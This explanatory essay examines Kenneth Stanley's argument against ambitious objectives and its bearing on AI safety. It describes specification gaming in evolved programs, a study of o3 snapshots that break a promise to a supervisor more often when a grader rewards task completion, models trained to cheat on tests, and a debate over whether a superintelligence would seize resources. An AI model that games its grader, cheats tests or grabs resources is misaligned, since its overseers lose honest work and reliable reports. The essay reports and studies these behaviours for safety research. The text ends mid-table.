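# Kenneth Stanley on AI Safety, Control and the Risks of Open-Ended Systems

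## Why Stanley thinks ambitious objectives mislead

Kenneth Stanley is a machine learning researcher who studies open-ended processes, such as biological evolution and human civilisation, which keep producing new and interesting things with no fixed destination. He taught computer science at the University of Central Florida and co-founded the start-up Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought to create Uber AI Labs, where he headed core AI research. From 2020 to 2022 he led the open-endedness team at OpenAI. With Joel Lehman, his former doctoral student, he invented the novelty search algorithm and wrote *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), a book for general readers which argues that pursuing an ambitious goal tends to get in the way of achieving it.

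Stanley's views on AI safety grow out of his argument about objectives, and he has given most of them in interviews. He discussed them on the Towards Data Science podcast, in SuperDataScience's *Open-Ended A.I* (September 2022), on Doom Debates (January 2025), and in *The Trap of the Objective* (October 2025), an episode of Jim O'Shaughnessy's Infinite Loops podcast. The argument predates these interviews and rests on experiments that he and his students had published by 2011.

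### Modest and ambitious objectives

Stanley uses "objective" to mean a target that someone has not yet reached and that they use to measure progress and choose their steps. He told SuperDataScience that his criticism does not apply to what he calls modest objectives, such as getting into better shape or driving to work. Millions of people have done these things and the intermediate steps are well known, so measuring progress makes sense.

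Ambitious objectives are different because nobody knows how to reach them. Reaching them depends on stepping stones, discoveries that make later discoveries possible and usually look nothing like what they lead to. The first computers ran on vacuum tubes. Stanley asked O'Shaughnessy to imagine someone in about 1850 gathering the brilliant scientists working on vacuum tubes and telling them to build a computer instead. They would have ended up with neither vacuum tubes nor a computer, since nothing about a vacuum tube suggested computation. Stanley calls an objective deceptive when its measure of progress leads away from the steps needed to reach it. (This sense of the word is unrelated to an AI deceiving people.) One of his examples is a traveller who tries to reach the moon by climbing a mountain. The altitude reading improves all the way to the summit, but the traveller can get no closer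 from there. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* states as a general rule that the more ambitious the objective, the less useful its measure of progress is for choosing a direction.

How informative this rule is depends on how one tells an ambitious objective from a modest one, and Stanley's argument is loose on this point. His test is whether the stepping stones are known, but people often learn that only by trying. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), the main technical paper on novelty search, defines a deceptive problem as one that a reasonable search algorithm will not solve in a reasonable time. Because this definition identifies deception by its result, it is nearly a truism that very hard objectives are deceptive. The claim worth testing is that when a search fails on a hard problem, pursuing the objective is often the cause, and a better algorithm or more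 effort would not fix it.

Stanley replaces progress towards a goal with interestingness, the informed judgment that something is worth exploring further. Listeners often take this as advice to act at random, which he rejects. Someone who has gardened all their life, for example, has a good sense of what is worth trying in a garden. He told O'Shaughnessy that such a judgment draws on more information than an objective does, because people know their own past in detail but know very little about a distant goal. The drawback is that nobody can measure interestingness, which differs from person to person. In 2022 Stanley thought that formalising it would be about as hard as building human-level AI.

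### Pictures that nobody was looking for

Stanley came to these views through Picbreeder, a website that his group opened in August 2007. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes how the site worked. A visitor saw fifteen images and picked the ones they liked, and the software produced mutated offspring of those. This repeated until the visitor saw something worth publishing. Anyone could then branch from a published image, breeding it further in their own direction. A small neural network drew each image by computing the colour of every point from its coordinates. An algorithm from Stanley's doctoral work, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), began with very simple networks and added parts to them over the generations. Random networks of this kind draw almost nothing but shapeless patterns, yet users kept finding butterflies, skulls and planets.

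Stanley made one of the finds himself, while breeding from an alien face that another user had published because he wanted more aliens. The eyes moved down the face until they looked like wheels, and from there he bred the picture into a passable car. He says he would never have chosen a face if he had wanted a car from the start. Aiming for a car worked once the wheels had appeared, because a car was then only a few visible steps away and had become a modest objective.

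Picbreeder kept a record of each lineage, so the group could check whether the car was a fluke. Secretan and colleagues report that users had bred 88.1% of the published images from someone's earlier image. An average image had about 151 generations behind it, spread over nearly ten earlier breeding sessions, although a single session lasted only about 20 generations. In his 2014 slides, *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley says the stepping stones to the site's top images "almost never resemble the final product", and shows the unlikely ancestors of a teapot, a skull, Jupiter, a penguin, a butterfly and a lamp.

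Those are examples, without a count or a measure of resemblance, and the full record is more mixed. Secretan and colleagues also show a chain of faces that grow steadily more detailed, and a landscape that one user bred in 14 generations from an earlier landscape, which had taken 40 generations from scratch. Resemblance evidently helps people refine a kind of picture they already have, while Stanley's pattern concerns how a new kind first appears. User ratings are also mixed evidence. Most top-rated images did not have top-rated parents, which is a good reason to keep unpopular ones. But a top-rated image had on average 0.37 top-rated children, against 0.09 for images overall, so present quality was of some use in predicting future quality.

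If the skull turned up only because nobody was looking for it, then looking for it should fail. Woolley and Stanley tested this idea in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011). They set six Picbreeder images as targets for the same algorithm and kind of network that had produced them. A program replaced the human chooser and scored each candidate by how closely its pixels, and the contrasts between neighbouring pixels, matched the target. They ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations per run, with 150 candidates per generation compared with 15 in Picbreeder.

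The simplest image reappeared in 14 runs, a crescent in 11 and an eye in one. The other three targets (a warped pattern, a butterfly and the skull) never reappeared. The skull had first appeared after 74 generations and the warped pattern after only five. The one successful run for the eye took 4,840 generations, compared with 12 originally.

The program's method of comparing images is open to criticism, but Woolley and Stanley argue that a better one would have done worse. The early ancestors of the eye image look nothing like an eye, so a stricter comparison would have rejected them sooner. The scoring could guide a search once the hard part was done. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure for the simplest image and left only five connection strengths to tune, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

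The complaint that the contest was unequal is harder to answer. Picbreeder produced a skull once, among thousands of pictures, without anyone requiring it to, and the researchers made that skull a target afterwards. Any particular result of a search with no set goal is improbable in advance. Woolley and Stanley accept this, and say that what needs explaining is why Picbreeder kept producing recognisable pictures of any kind. They add that even a person who set out to breed the skull from scratch would almost certainly fail. So the experiment is good evidence that trying to match the target is a poor way to reach a skull, but it gives no reason to think another method would produce one on request.

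Picbreeder also depended heavily on its users, so it could not show that a machine can explore well without a goal. People judged every image, and the ten users who published the most, about 2% of those registered, accounted for over half of the top-rated images.

### Novelty search

Stanley and Lehman chose novelty as a stand-in for interestingness that a computer could calculate. Novelty search selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Lehman and Stanley tested a version of it on mazes.

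1. Start with a population of 250 simple neural networks, each of which controls a simulated robot.
2. Let each robot run for a fixed time and record its behaviour, which here means only the place where it ends up.
3. Give each robot a novelty score by comparing that place with the places where other robots have ended, both in the current population and in a permanent archive.
4. Add the robot to the archive if its score exceeds a threshold.
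5. Breed from the highest scorers, with mutations, and repeat.

The score of a behaviour x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the recorded behaviour most similar to x, μ₂ the next most similar, and so on. In the maze, dist is the squared straight-line distance between two robots' end points, and k was 15. A robot that stops in a corner where fifteen others have stopped scores close to zero, while one that stops somewhere new scores high, whether or not it is near the exit. The experimenters checked each robot against the goal only to know when to stop the search.

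The rival method used the same algorithm and settings but scored each robot by how close to the goal it finished. A third version selected robots at random. The mazes had dead ends that led towards the goal, and the hard one forced a robot to travel well away from the goal before reaching it. Lehman and Stanley also ran the first two methods on a copy of the hard maze with two walls removed, so that robots could wander off into empty space.

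| Robots selected for | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze, two walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs solved | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Nothing (chance) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not run |

On the medium maze, novelty search and the search for closeness to the goal both always succeeded, but the search for closeness needed about three times as many trials on average (56,334 against 18,274). On the hard maze, the search for closeness did no better than chance, whether it succeeded three times, as the paper first reports, or four, as a later passage says. Novelty search also did better in a second task, which used a simulated two-legged robot. Over 50 runs, it produced walkers that covered an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres when walkers were selected for distance.

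Straight-line distance is a poor measure of progress through a maze, and measuring distance along the corridors would have removed the trap. But someone must already know the corridors to write that measure, and the objective is then modest. Lehman and Stanley make this point about hand-built training schedules, which require someone to identify the stepping stones beforehand.

The sceptic has a stronger objection to how behaviour was described. The designers had the algorithm compare robots by where they ended up, in a task whose goal is an end point. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, which treated robots in quite different places as alike, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Cruder descriptions did little harm as long as they still distinguished distant places. Novelty search therefore needs no measure of progress, but someone must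 specify which differences count, which is easy in a maze or a walking task.

### Constraints and open-endedness

The search also relied on the maze's outer walls. Without them, a robot can always find a new patch of empty ground, so it can keep doing something novel without learning to navigate corridors. The walls limited what counted as a candidate but did not steer the search toward a goal. Where a task has no natural walls, Lehman and Stanley suggest that designers could add a "minimal criterion", a condition that every candidate must meet to be kept.

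Stanley's model of a process without an objective is evolution. He does not count survival and reproduction as its objective, because an objective is something not yet reached. Every living organism comes from an unbroken line of ancestors that reproduced, so life has met this condition from the start. The condition removes organisms that fail it but does not rank those that pass. A bacterium and an albatross both pass, and neither is closer to an objective.

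Many biologists would answer that natural selection is a matter of degree, since organisms that leave more offspring displace those that leave fewer. Lehman and Stanley offer their account as an alternative. They draw on biologists such as Stephen Jay Gould and Michael Lynch, who doubt that selection explains the growth of complexity, and they call this view controversial. Stanley's argument does not need that view, because even if selection is a matter of degree, reproductive success never measured how close a lineage had come to flight or to a human brain.

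Removing the final goal leaves an open-ended process. Lehman and Stanley first define open-endedness as "the continual production of novelty". But a robot could keep ending its runs in slightly different spots of a maze forever, and no human observer would care. Lehman and Stanley therefore also require the new things to be interesting, though no formula in the paper expresses this requirement. In 2022 Stanley told SuperDataScience that the best algorithms could keep producing interesting things for days or perhaps weeks before they ran out.

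Stanley does not present novelty search as a better way of getting what one wants. It solves a maze because a robot confined there soon runs out of other things to do. In the same interview, he said that in a wide-open domain it may find something good, but nobody can say what. For reaching one particular thing that no one knows how to reach, he said, "There is just no formula for that." Lehman and Stanley likewise warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better", and suggest refining its discoveries afterwards with an ordinary objective. A later family of methods, called quality diversity, combines novelty search with objectives. Stanley concludes from the mazes that objectives are "an absolute embarrassment" because they lost to an algorithm that has no information about the goal. This is a warning for anyone who needs one specific ambitious result, but it does not give them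 a method for reaching it.

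## What deceptive objectives imply for telling an AI what to do

Stanley's warning about objectives resembles a standard worry in AI safety, that a system built to maximise some score will do so in a way nobody wanted. In both cases, the score rises without anything getting better. But the causes differ, so fixing one problem can fail to fix the other.

### Two failures in one maze

Suppose someone uses a score to track what they want, and a search makes small changes and keeps the ones that raise the score. The objective is deceptive if the highest score comes with what the person wants, but the search gets stuck at a lower score that no small change can improve. It is misspecified if something can reach the highest score without providing what the person wants.

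Both can happen in one maze. A robot starts 10 metres from the exit. U is 1 if the robot gets out and 0 otherwise. A sensor on the robot reads the straight-line distance to the exit, and V is 20 minus the reading. One corridor runs towards the exit but ends at a wall 2 metres short of it. The only way out leads back past the start to a corner 14 metres from the exit, then round to the exit.

| Situation | True distance | Sensor reading | V | U |
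|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 m | 10 m | 10 | 0 |
| End of the blind corridor | 2 m | 2 m | 18 | 0 |
| Far corner on the way out | 14 m | 14 m | 6 | 0 |
| Exit | 0 m | 0 m | 20 | 1 |
| End of the blind corridor, sensor covered | 2 m | 0 m | 20 | 0 |

A search that accepts only improvements raises the robot's score from 10 to 18 and then gets stuck, because the way out passes through a score of 6. The target is fine, since the exit has the top score and is where the robot should be. Now suppose the robot can cover its own sensor, which makes it read zero. At the end of the blind corridor, this raises V from 18 to 20 in one step, so the search reaches the top score while the robot is still behind a wall.

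Measuring distance along the corridors would keep the robot from getting stuck in the dead end, but covering the sensor would still score 20. Sealing the sensor would prevent the tampering but leave the robot stuck at 18. A more thorough search, which tolerates a falling score for a while, can find the way out. It is also more likely to find the sensor trick, and V doesn't score the exit any higher. So better search helps with deceptive objectives but makes misspecified ones more dangerous.

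Stanley's thesis is about objectives that can be deceptive even when they are worth achieving, as building a computer is in his story about vacuum tubes. The specification problem in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) is instead mainly about scores that a system can maximise without doing what the people who set the scores wanted. Researchers call that specification gaming, or reward hacking.

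*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which Stanley co-wrote, collects anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. Many describe systems that scored well without doing what the researchers wanted. In 1994 Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average ground speed over ten seconds, hoping that they would learn to walk, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A program-repair system scored candidate programs by how closely their output matched target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring function then gave perfect marks to that program and all the others.

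The same paper has a good example of deception. In Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves and compete, Richard Lenski's team studied how programs evolved the ability to test whether two numbers are equal, the most complex function available to them. Several lineages evolved this ability through mutations that made them less fit, and in two cases a mutation cut fitness by half. A search that accepted only improvements would have discarded those mutants. But the function evolved in about half of the populations, so a drop in the score does not always lead a search away from its goal.

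Stanley's argument implies that a rising score on a specified objective is weak evidence of progress. Someone watching only V in the maze would see it climb from 10 to 18 and then to 20, though the robot made no progress toward leaving.

Much else about deceptive objectives does not carry over to misspecified ones. A deceptive objective is usually detectable because the score stalls below its maximum, whereas a perfect score on a misspecified objective looks just like success. Stanley also exempts modest objectives, those with well-known intermediate steps, but these can still be misspecified. In another of the anecdotes, a system had to repair a program that sorts numbers, which programmers have long known how to do. It made the program return an empty list, and the tests accepted this because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

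### Does dropping the objective help?

Novelty search doesn't measure closeness to a goal, which removes one danger, that someone will set the wrong goal. If a search maximises V and one candidate finds a loophole, the others all converge on it. In novelty search, a loophole is new only the first time it is found, so the search moves on.

But someone still has to specify which differences in behaviour count, such as where a robot ends up, and something has to record them. If the record came from the robot's own sensor, a robot that sat in a corner and produced a different false reading on every run would look novel every time. The designers' description of behaviour is a specification too, and a search can satisfy it without doing anything they would call new.

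A search for variety can also get round restrictions its designers thought they had imposed. Lehman and colleagues describe a robot arm whose designers wanted it to move a small box to as many different places on a table as possible. They used MAP-Elites, a quality diversity algorithm, and in one experiment they disabled the gripper so that the arm could only push the box. The algorithm found ways to hit the box that forced the gripper open, and the arm could then pick the box up and carry it. This was harmless, and even impressive, but the experimenters had not meant to allow it.

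Stanley would replace objectives with interestingness, which counting differences alone does not capture. *OMNI* (2023), a paper he co-wrote, proposes a way to build interestingness into an algorithm. It uses a language model to judge which tasks an AI agent should learn next, because language models are trained on a great deal of human writing and may have learned what people find interesting. The successor to *OMNI*, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a model invent a new task and write the code for its environment. A model then judges whether the task is interesting compared with the most similar tasks in the system's archive. The prompt covers qualities such as novelty, surprise and whether the task is worthwhile.

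This is a clever answer to a problem that Stanley had considered about as hard as building human-level AI. It also brings back the gap between U and V. U is now whether an informed person would find a task worth exploring, and V is the model's judgment of that. How much the two differ should depend on how strongly the system is optimized for the judge's approval. Using the judge only to filter proposals applies fairly light pressure, while training the proposer to win approval would apply much more.

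Machines can sometimes judge what is interesting. The Innovation Engine, another system that Lehman and colleagues describe, evolved images and used neural networks to evaluate how interesting they were. Many of the images were recognisable to people, and one won an award at a university art competition whose visitors did not know where it came from. The researchers chose which images to submit, though, so the award is weak evidence about the rest of the output.

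A toy experiment in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows what can happen under stronger pressure. Zhong trained a small language model on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself. The model rated each of its answers from 0 to 9 with no criteria, and the rating became the reward. In one of the 60 runs, the model learned to announce a well-structured draft and "a full Band 10/10" in its replies. Other runs drifted into professions of universal love, party loyalty or strings of hyphenated words. The model was not judging interestingness, and the judge changed during training because the same network wrote and rated the answers. Still, the experiment suggests that it is risky to use a judge with no fixed standard as a source of reward.

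### Training a model to please its grader

The evolved programs that deleted files or returned empty lists had no representation of how their scores came about, and their loopholes were found through blind variation. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a language model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Unlike those programs, a capable model can learn what graders tend to check and aim for that directly, which researchers call reward-seeking.

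It is hard to detect whether a model does what its developers want or what its grader rewards, because both kinds of model behave alike whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour. Similarly, if one robot leaves a maze by tracking the exit and another by tracking a sensor reading, they do the same thing as long as the sensor works.

To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, including memos and articles (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise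 to a supervisor.

They needed to describe both parties because a model that reads only about the grader may infer that everyone else wants the same thing. They also tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or leadership. In a test with short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

The main results come from snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model taken during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. An earlier snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

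Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users or leadership, while their choices between other parties changed little. In a separate experiment, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

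These figures come from coding tasks, and the effect varied between evaluations. Reading about honesty may also have affected the models, since both sets of documents made the early snapshot break fewer promises than before. But that would not explain why the late snapshot responded so differently to the two sets. The results are good evidence that training against a grader can produce a model whose good behaviour depends on the grader rewarding it.

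Training can also spread a habit that the reward never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Let s be a score for how strongly an answer shows some trait, and T the average of s over the model's answers. Let ω be the probability of an answer after a training step divided by its probability before. If a given answer always has the same trait score, then

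ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

A trait becomes more common when the answers that training makes more likely show more of it than average. Suppose there are four equally likely answers, and only the first two show the trait. If a training step multiplies their probabilities by 1.4, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6, the trait's share rises from 0.50 to 0.65. That rise of 0.15 equals the covariance between the multipliers and the trait, whatever caused the probabilities to change.

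Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training prompt included a suggested answer from the user, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests.

The reward itself was sound, because the model received it only for correct answers. Following suggestions beats guessing among four options, so training moved towards it. But a model that always follows suggestions can be right only as often as they are. Where half of them were wrong, it would have received about half the available reward, much like the robot at the end of the blind corridor. So deceptive objectives occur in language models as well, although the run lasted only 100 updates and longer training might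 have overcome this one.

Reward-seeking in particular could spread because working out what the grader checks can raise reward in every training environment, whereas a habit that helps in only one environment is reinforced only there. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explores this in a toy mathematical model and hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however unlikely it was at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

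If variety does favour reward-seeking, that is awkward for open-endedness research, because systems like *OMNI-EPIC* exist to produce an endless variety of tasks. If each task comes with an automatic reward, the variety that makes an agent more capable may also make it a better reward-seeker. But doing what the developers intend also earns reward in every environment whose grader is accurate, so flawed graders, rather than variety itself, favour reward-seeking over good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues compared early training with late training and did not vary the number of environments, so their results fit the hypothesis but do not test it.

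### Two skulls

A specification normally describes what a system should output. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley show how much this can leave unspecified. They used gradient descent, the standard training method, to train a new network to reproduce the Picbreeder skull. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all of a network's connection strengths to reduce the error.

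Three attempts to train a network with Picbreeder's original irregular wiring got stuck. When the researchers rebuilt the wiring as ordinary dense layers and started again from random connection strengths, training reproduced the skull almost perfectly. This qualifies the earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley, in which evolutionary search never reached the skull in 20 runs. Whether a target is deceptive evidently depends on the target, the search method and the kind of network. But gradient descent needed the finished picture to copy, while Picbreeder's users had found the skull without a picture to work from.

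The two networks draw the same skull in very different ways. Each neuron's activity across the picture can itself be viewed as a picture, so the researchers could see how each network built up its output. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and stays, and separate neurons handle features such as the eyes and mouth. In the gradient-descent network, the neurons' pictures are a patchwork with no clear symmetry until the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, meaning that things that belong together are split (fractured) and things that should be independent are mixed (entangled).

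They then varied one connection strength at a time and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder network, varying one connection opened and closed the skull's mouth, and varying another made it wink. In the other network, such changes smeared the image and broke its symmetry. The same contrast appeared with a butterfly and an apple. In the Picbreeder apple, varying a single connection swung the stem from side to side.

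The comparison favours Picbreeder in one respect. Its networks descend from many generations whose mutated offspring had to appeal to users, so they had been through many rounds of the kind of change the test makes. Gradient descent never rewarded a network for coping with that. The networks do differ, but it is less clear that pursuing an objective caused the difference. Kumar and colleagues think the order in which features appear matters. Symmetry appeared early in the skull's ancestry, and later images built on it. They also think that growing the networks from small ones, as Picbreeder did, probably helped. When Woolley and Stanley used the same algorithm to match a target, the networks that succeeded were more bloated than the originals. This suggests that the objective plays a part, but the comparison covers only a few small pictures.

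Kumar and colleagues worry that fractured representations will hurt generalisation, creativity and further learning, but they draw no conclusion about safety. Their result matters for specification because the target covered every pixel and both networks met it, so checking the output more carefully would not have told them apart. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), a theoretical paper that takes up the hypothesis, makes the general point that two representations can match on everything observed and still differ once someone intervenes.

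A network's internal disorder would make no difference to its behaviour if the network were never retrained and someone had checked every possible input. But nobody can check every input to a large language model, and developers keep training it. A model could pass every test of a desired behaviour and then lose that behaviour in unexpected places after an unrelated update, because what looked like one rule was really many separate ones. The skull experiment makes this conceivable but does not show that it happens.

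The paper's evidence on large models is suggestive at best. GPT-3, an early language model, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, then got the same sum wrong three times when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that the fracture may still be there, hidden by better coverage. That may be right, but if mistakes count as evidence of fracture and correct answers don't count against it, behaviour alone cannot show whether it is there. Examining a network's internals is more informative. The paper cites researchers who did this with a network trained on moves in the board game Othello and found that it tracked the board with a large collection of narrow local rules instead of the general rules of the game.

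## Would a superintelligence have goals, and how dangerous would it be?

Stanley thinks it is wrong to picture a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in all areas, as a system that pursues a goal. Most arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe assume such a system, whether its developers set the goal or it picked the goal up in training. He argued against this picture in Doom Debates' *Debate with a former OpenAI Research Team Lead* (2025), where he debated the host, Liron Shapira, whose podcast aims to warn the public that AI may soon cause human extinction.

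The conversation wandered, but Stanley's argument comes down to four premises:

1. Open-ended creativity is what most distinguishes human intelligence.
2. A superintelligence would have to be creative in the same way.
3. Nobody can foresee which stepping stones lead where, so even a superintelligence would have to experiment.
4. Fixed, ambitious goals get in the way of discovery.

Stanley concludes that a superintelligence would follow many interests instead of organising itself around goals. From this he infers that it would not behave as predicted by instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. He also infers that it would avoid extreme acts to serve one interest, because they would sacrifice too many of its others.

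### Is creativity essential?

Stanley described creativity as central to intelligence well before the debate. In 2022 he told SuperDataScience that without open-endedness people would be "just robots", and that machine learning was mainly getting machines to do what people had already done. He made a stronger claim in Tech Brew's *Lila Sciences aims to build AI that thinks outside the box* (2025), an article about his current employer, saying that a machine that cannot be genuinely creative is not at the human level, whatever else it can do. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues likewise argue in the Google DeepMind position paper *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) that any superhuman AI must be open-ended.

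They do not agree about goals, however. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) summarises their definition of an open-ended system as one that keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. A program trained only to win at Go could meet this definition if its play kept surprising human experts and teaching them something. So a superintelligence could be open-ended in this sense and still have one fixed goal.

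Human creativity raises a similar difficulty. Civilisation as a whole has no goal, but the people, firms and governments within it have many, and much of what is new comes from pursuing them. We can therefore infer little about the agents within a process from its lack of an overall goal.

Stanley might not call a system that never had an original idea superintelligent, even if it could do anything people already know how to do, faster and in thousands of copies. Such a system could still do enormous damage, and the usual worries about goals would apply to it.

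Agents without a set target are possible. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, for example, replaces Picbreeder's human users with models that handle both images and text. But Stanley's argument depends on the stronger claim that the most capable systems will all lack a set target.

### Building a computer in 1844

Stanley's story about vacuum tubes came up again in the debate, this time set in 1844, about a century before the early electronic computer ENIAC. He said that a direct attempt to build a computer then would have failed, because its builders would have passed over the curiosity-driven work that led to vacuum tubes. Shapira replied that this only shows how little foresight people have, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could have worked out what a computer needs and built one directly. Stanley answered that a superintelligence would have better hypotheses than people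 do, but would still have to test them.

The history of computing partly supports each of them. Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, in the 1830s, so at least one person in 1844 did have a computer as his objective, though he never finished it. Telegraph engineers already had electromagnetic relays, which are switches operated by an electric current, and in 1941 Konrad Zuse built a programmable computer out of relays. Someone in 1844 who understood what relays could do would not have needed vacuum tubes, which favours Shapira. But relays were available only because people had wanted telegraphs, and a relay computer is far slower than an electronic one.

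A toy calculation shows what the two men disagree about. Suppose a discovery lies d steps away. Each step offers k equally plausible directions, only one of which leads on, and nobody can tell whether a path was right until the end of it. Trying every path takes k^d attempts, so someone who can afford B attempts can reach targets up to this many steps away:

d = log B / log k

With a million attempts and four plausible directions at each step, the limit is about 10 steps. A better judge who narrowed the four directions to two would reach about 20 steps, and one who narrowed them to an average of 1.1 would reach about 145.

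Stanley is right that a limit remains as long as k is above 1. But a system could push that limit much further out without being close to omniscient. If it saw twice as far ahead as people do, it could plan for things they cannot. The important question is how good a superintelligence's guesses would be, and we cannot answer it with a story about what people failed to foresee.

Stanley's answer is the least convincing part of his case. He accepted that humans are better than chimpanzees at optimising (finding ways to reach a chosen end), and that some form of intelligence could dominate people as people dominate monkeys. But when Shapira asked whether an AI could far surpass humans at optimising, Stanley said no, and added that humans might already be near the peak, though he did not know. His reason was that nobody can foresee which stepping stones lead to a distant goal. The calculation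 suggests that somewhat better guesses would let an optimiser see a good deal further ahead.

The need to experiment still matters for safety because experiments take time and equipment, which would give people some chance to notice what a system was doing. That chance would be smaller if the system needed few experiments or could run them quickly.

### Targets that AI has reached and missed

Evidence that emerged after the debate challenges Stanley's claim that ambitious goals hinder discovery. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the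 determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants of large tables are easy to compute, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute permanents grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

This target was set in advance and nobody knew the steps to it, so it was ambitious by Stanley's own test. He could reply that the steps must have been closer than anyone realised, which would make the objective modest. But if solving a problem is enough to show that it was modest, no success can ever count as evidence against his view.

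A better reply for Stanley is that the proofs may depend on decades of mathematics that people did for other reasons, just as aiming for a car worked in Picbreeder once the wheels had appeared. Mathematicians can check this by looking at how much of the proofs' machinery already existed and what it was for. Stanley also distinguishes solving a given problem from having an interesting idea without knowing what the problem is, and told Tech Brew that work on AI reasoning is mostly about solving given problems. Someone had to decide that the permanent was worth asking about, and it is much less clear whether machines can make such choices well. According to *What makes a theorem interesting?*, existing exploring agents either define what is interesting by their own history or ask a language model, without comparing the answers with what people select.

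These replies support a weaker claim. If aiming at a target works whenever enough groundwork exists, even when no person can tell that it exists, a superintelligence has less reason to avoid goals. If it were better than people at recognising achievable targets, it might set itself more of them. However, mathematics is a favourable case because a system can check a proof without a laboratory. The proofs are therefore little evidence about whether anyone could have skipped the experiments that led to the computer.

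AI has done worse on a target that required experiments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still did not match it.

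These results fit the view that discovery takes a lot of trial and error, but they do not show that having a goal held the models back. To test that, someone would have to let similar models explore the same area without a target and compare what they found. The method's inventors were presumably trying to improve training too.

Stanley's team also works with goals. Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) describes projects to find new mRNA medicines and to make quantum dots, crystals useful in electronics. David D'Ambrosio, a principal scientist on the team, says a grounded goal helps focus the research. Stanley calls open-endedness "mission critical" for a company whose primary mission is to create scientific superintelligence.

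So exploration can serve an objective, which leaves a gap in the argument from creativity to interests. An agent with an ambitious goal could accept everything Stanley says about stepping stones and have good reason to explore widely for a while, but no reason to give up the goal.

### Interests and instrumental convergence

Nick Bostrom gave a standard statement of instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because these would help them achieve almost any final goal in almost any situation. Examples include preserving themselves, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring more resources. When Shapira asked whether a superintelligence would behave like this, Stanley said he didn't think so, because the thesis assumes that such systems will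 end up organised around goals.

Shapira suggested that a superintelligence that found the idea of going to Pluto interesting might enslave humanity to get there. Stanley thought that a system with many interests would not, because extreme efforts to reach Pluto would take too much away from everything else it wanted to explore. A system that cared only about Pluto would not have that reason to hold back.

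This point about Pluto is sensible, but it does not apply to resources. Suppose a system has ten interests, and spending r units on any one of them is worth √r, so each extra unit adds less than the one before.

| What the system does | System with ten interests | System that cares only about Pluto |
|---|---|---|
| Spends 100 units on Pluto alone | 10 | 10 |
| Spreads 100 units evenly over its interests | 31.6 | 10 |
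| Takes another 100 units from people and spreads all 200 evenly | 44.7 | 14.1 |

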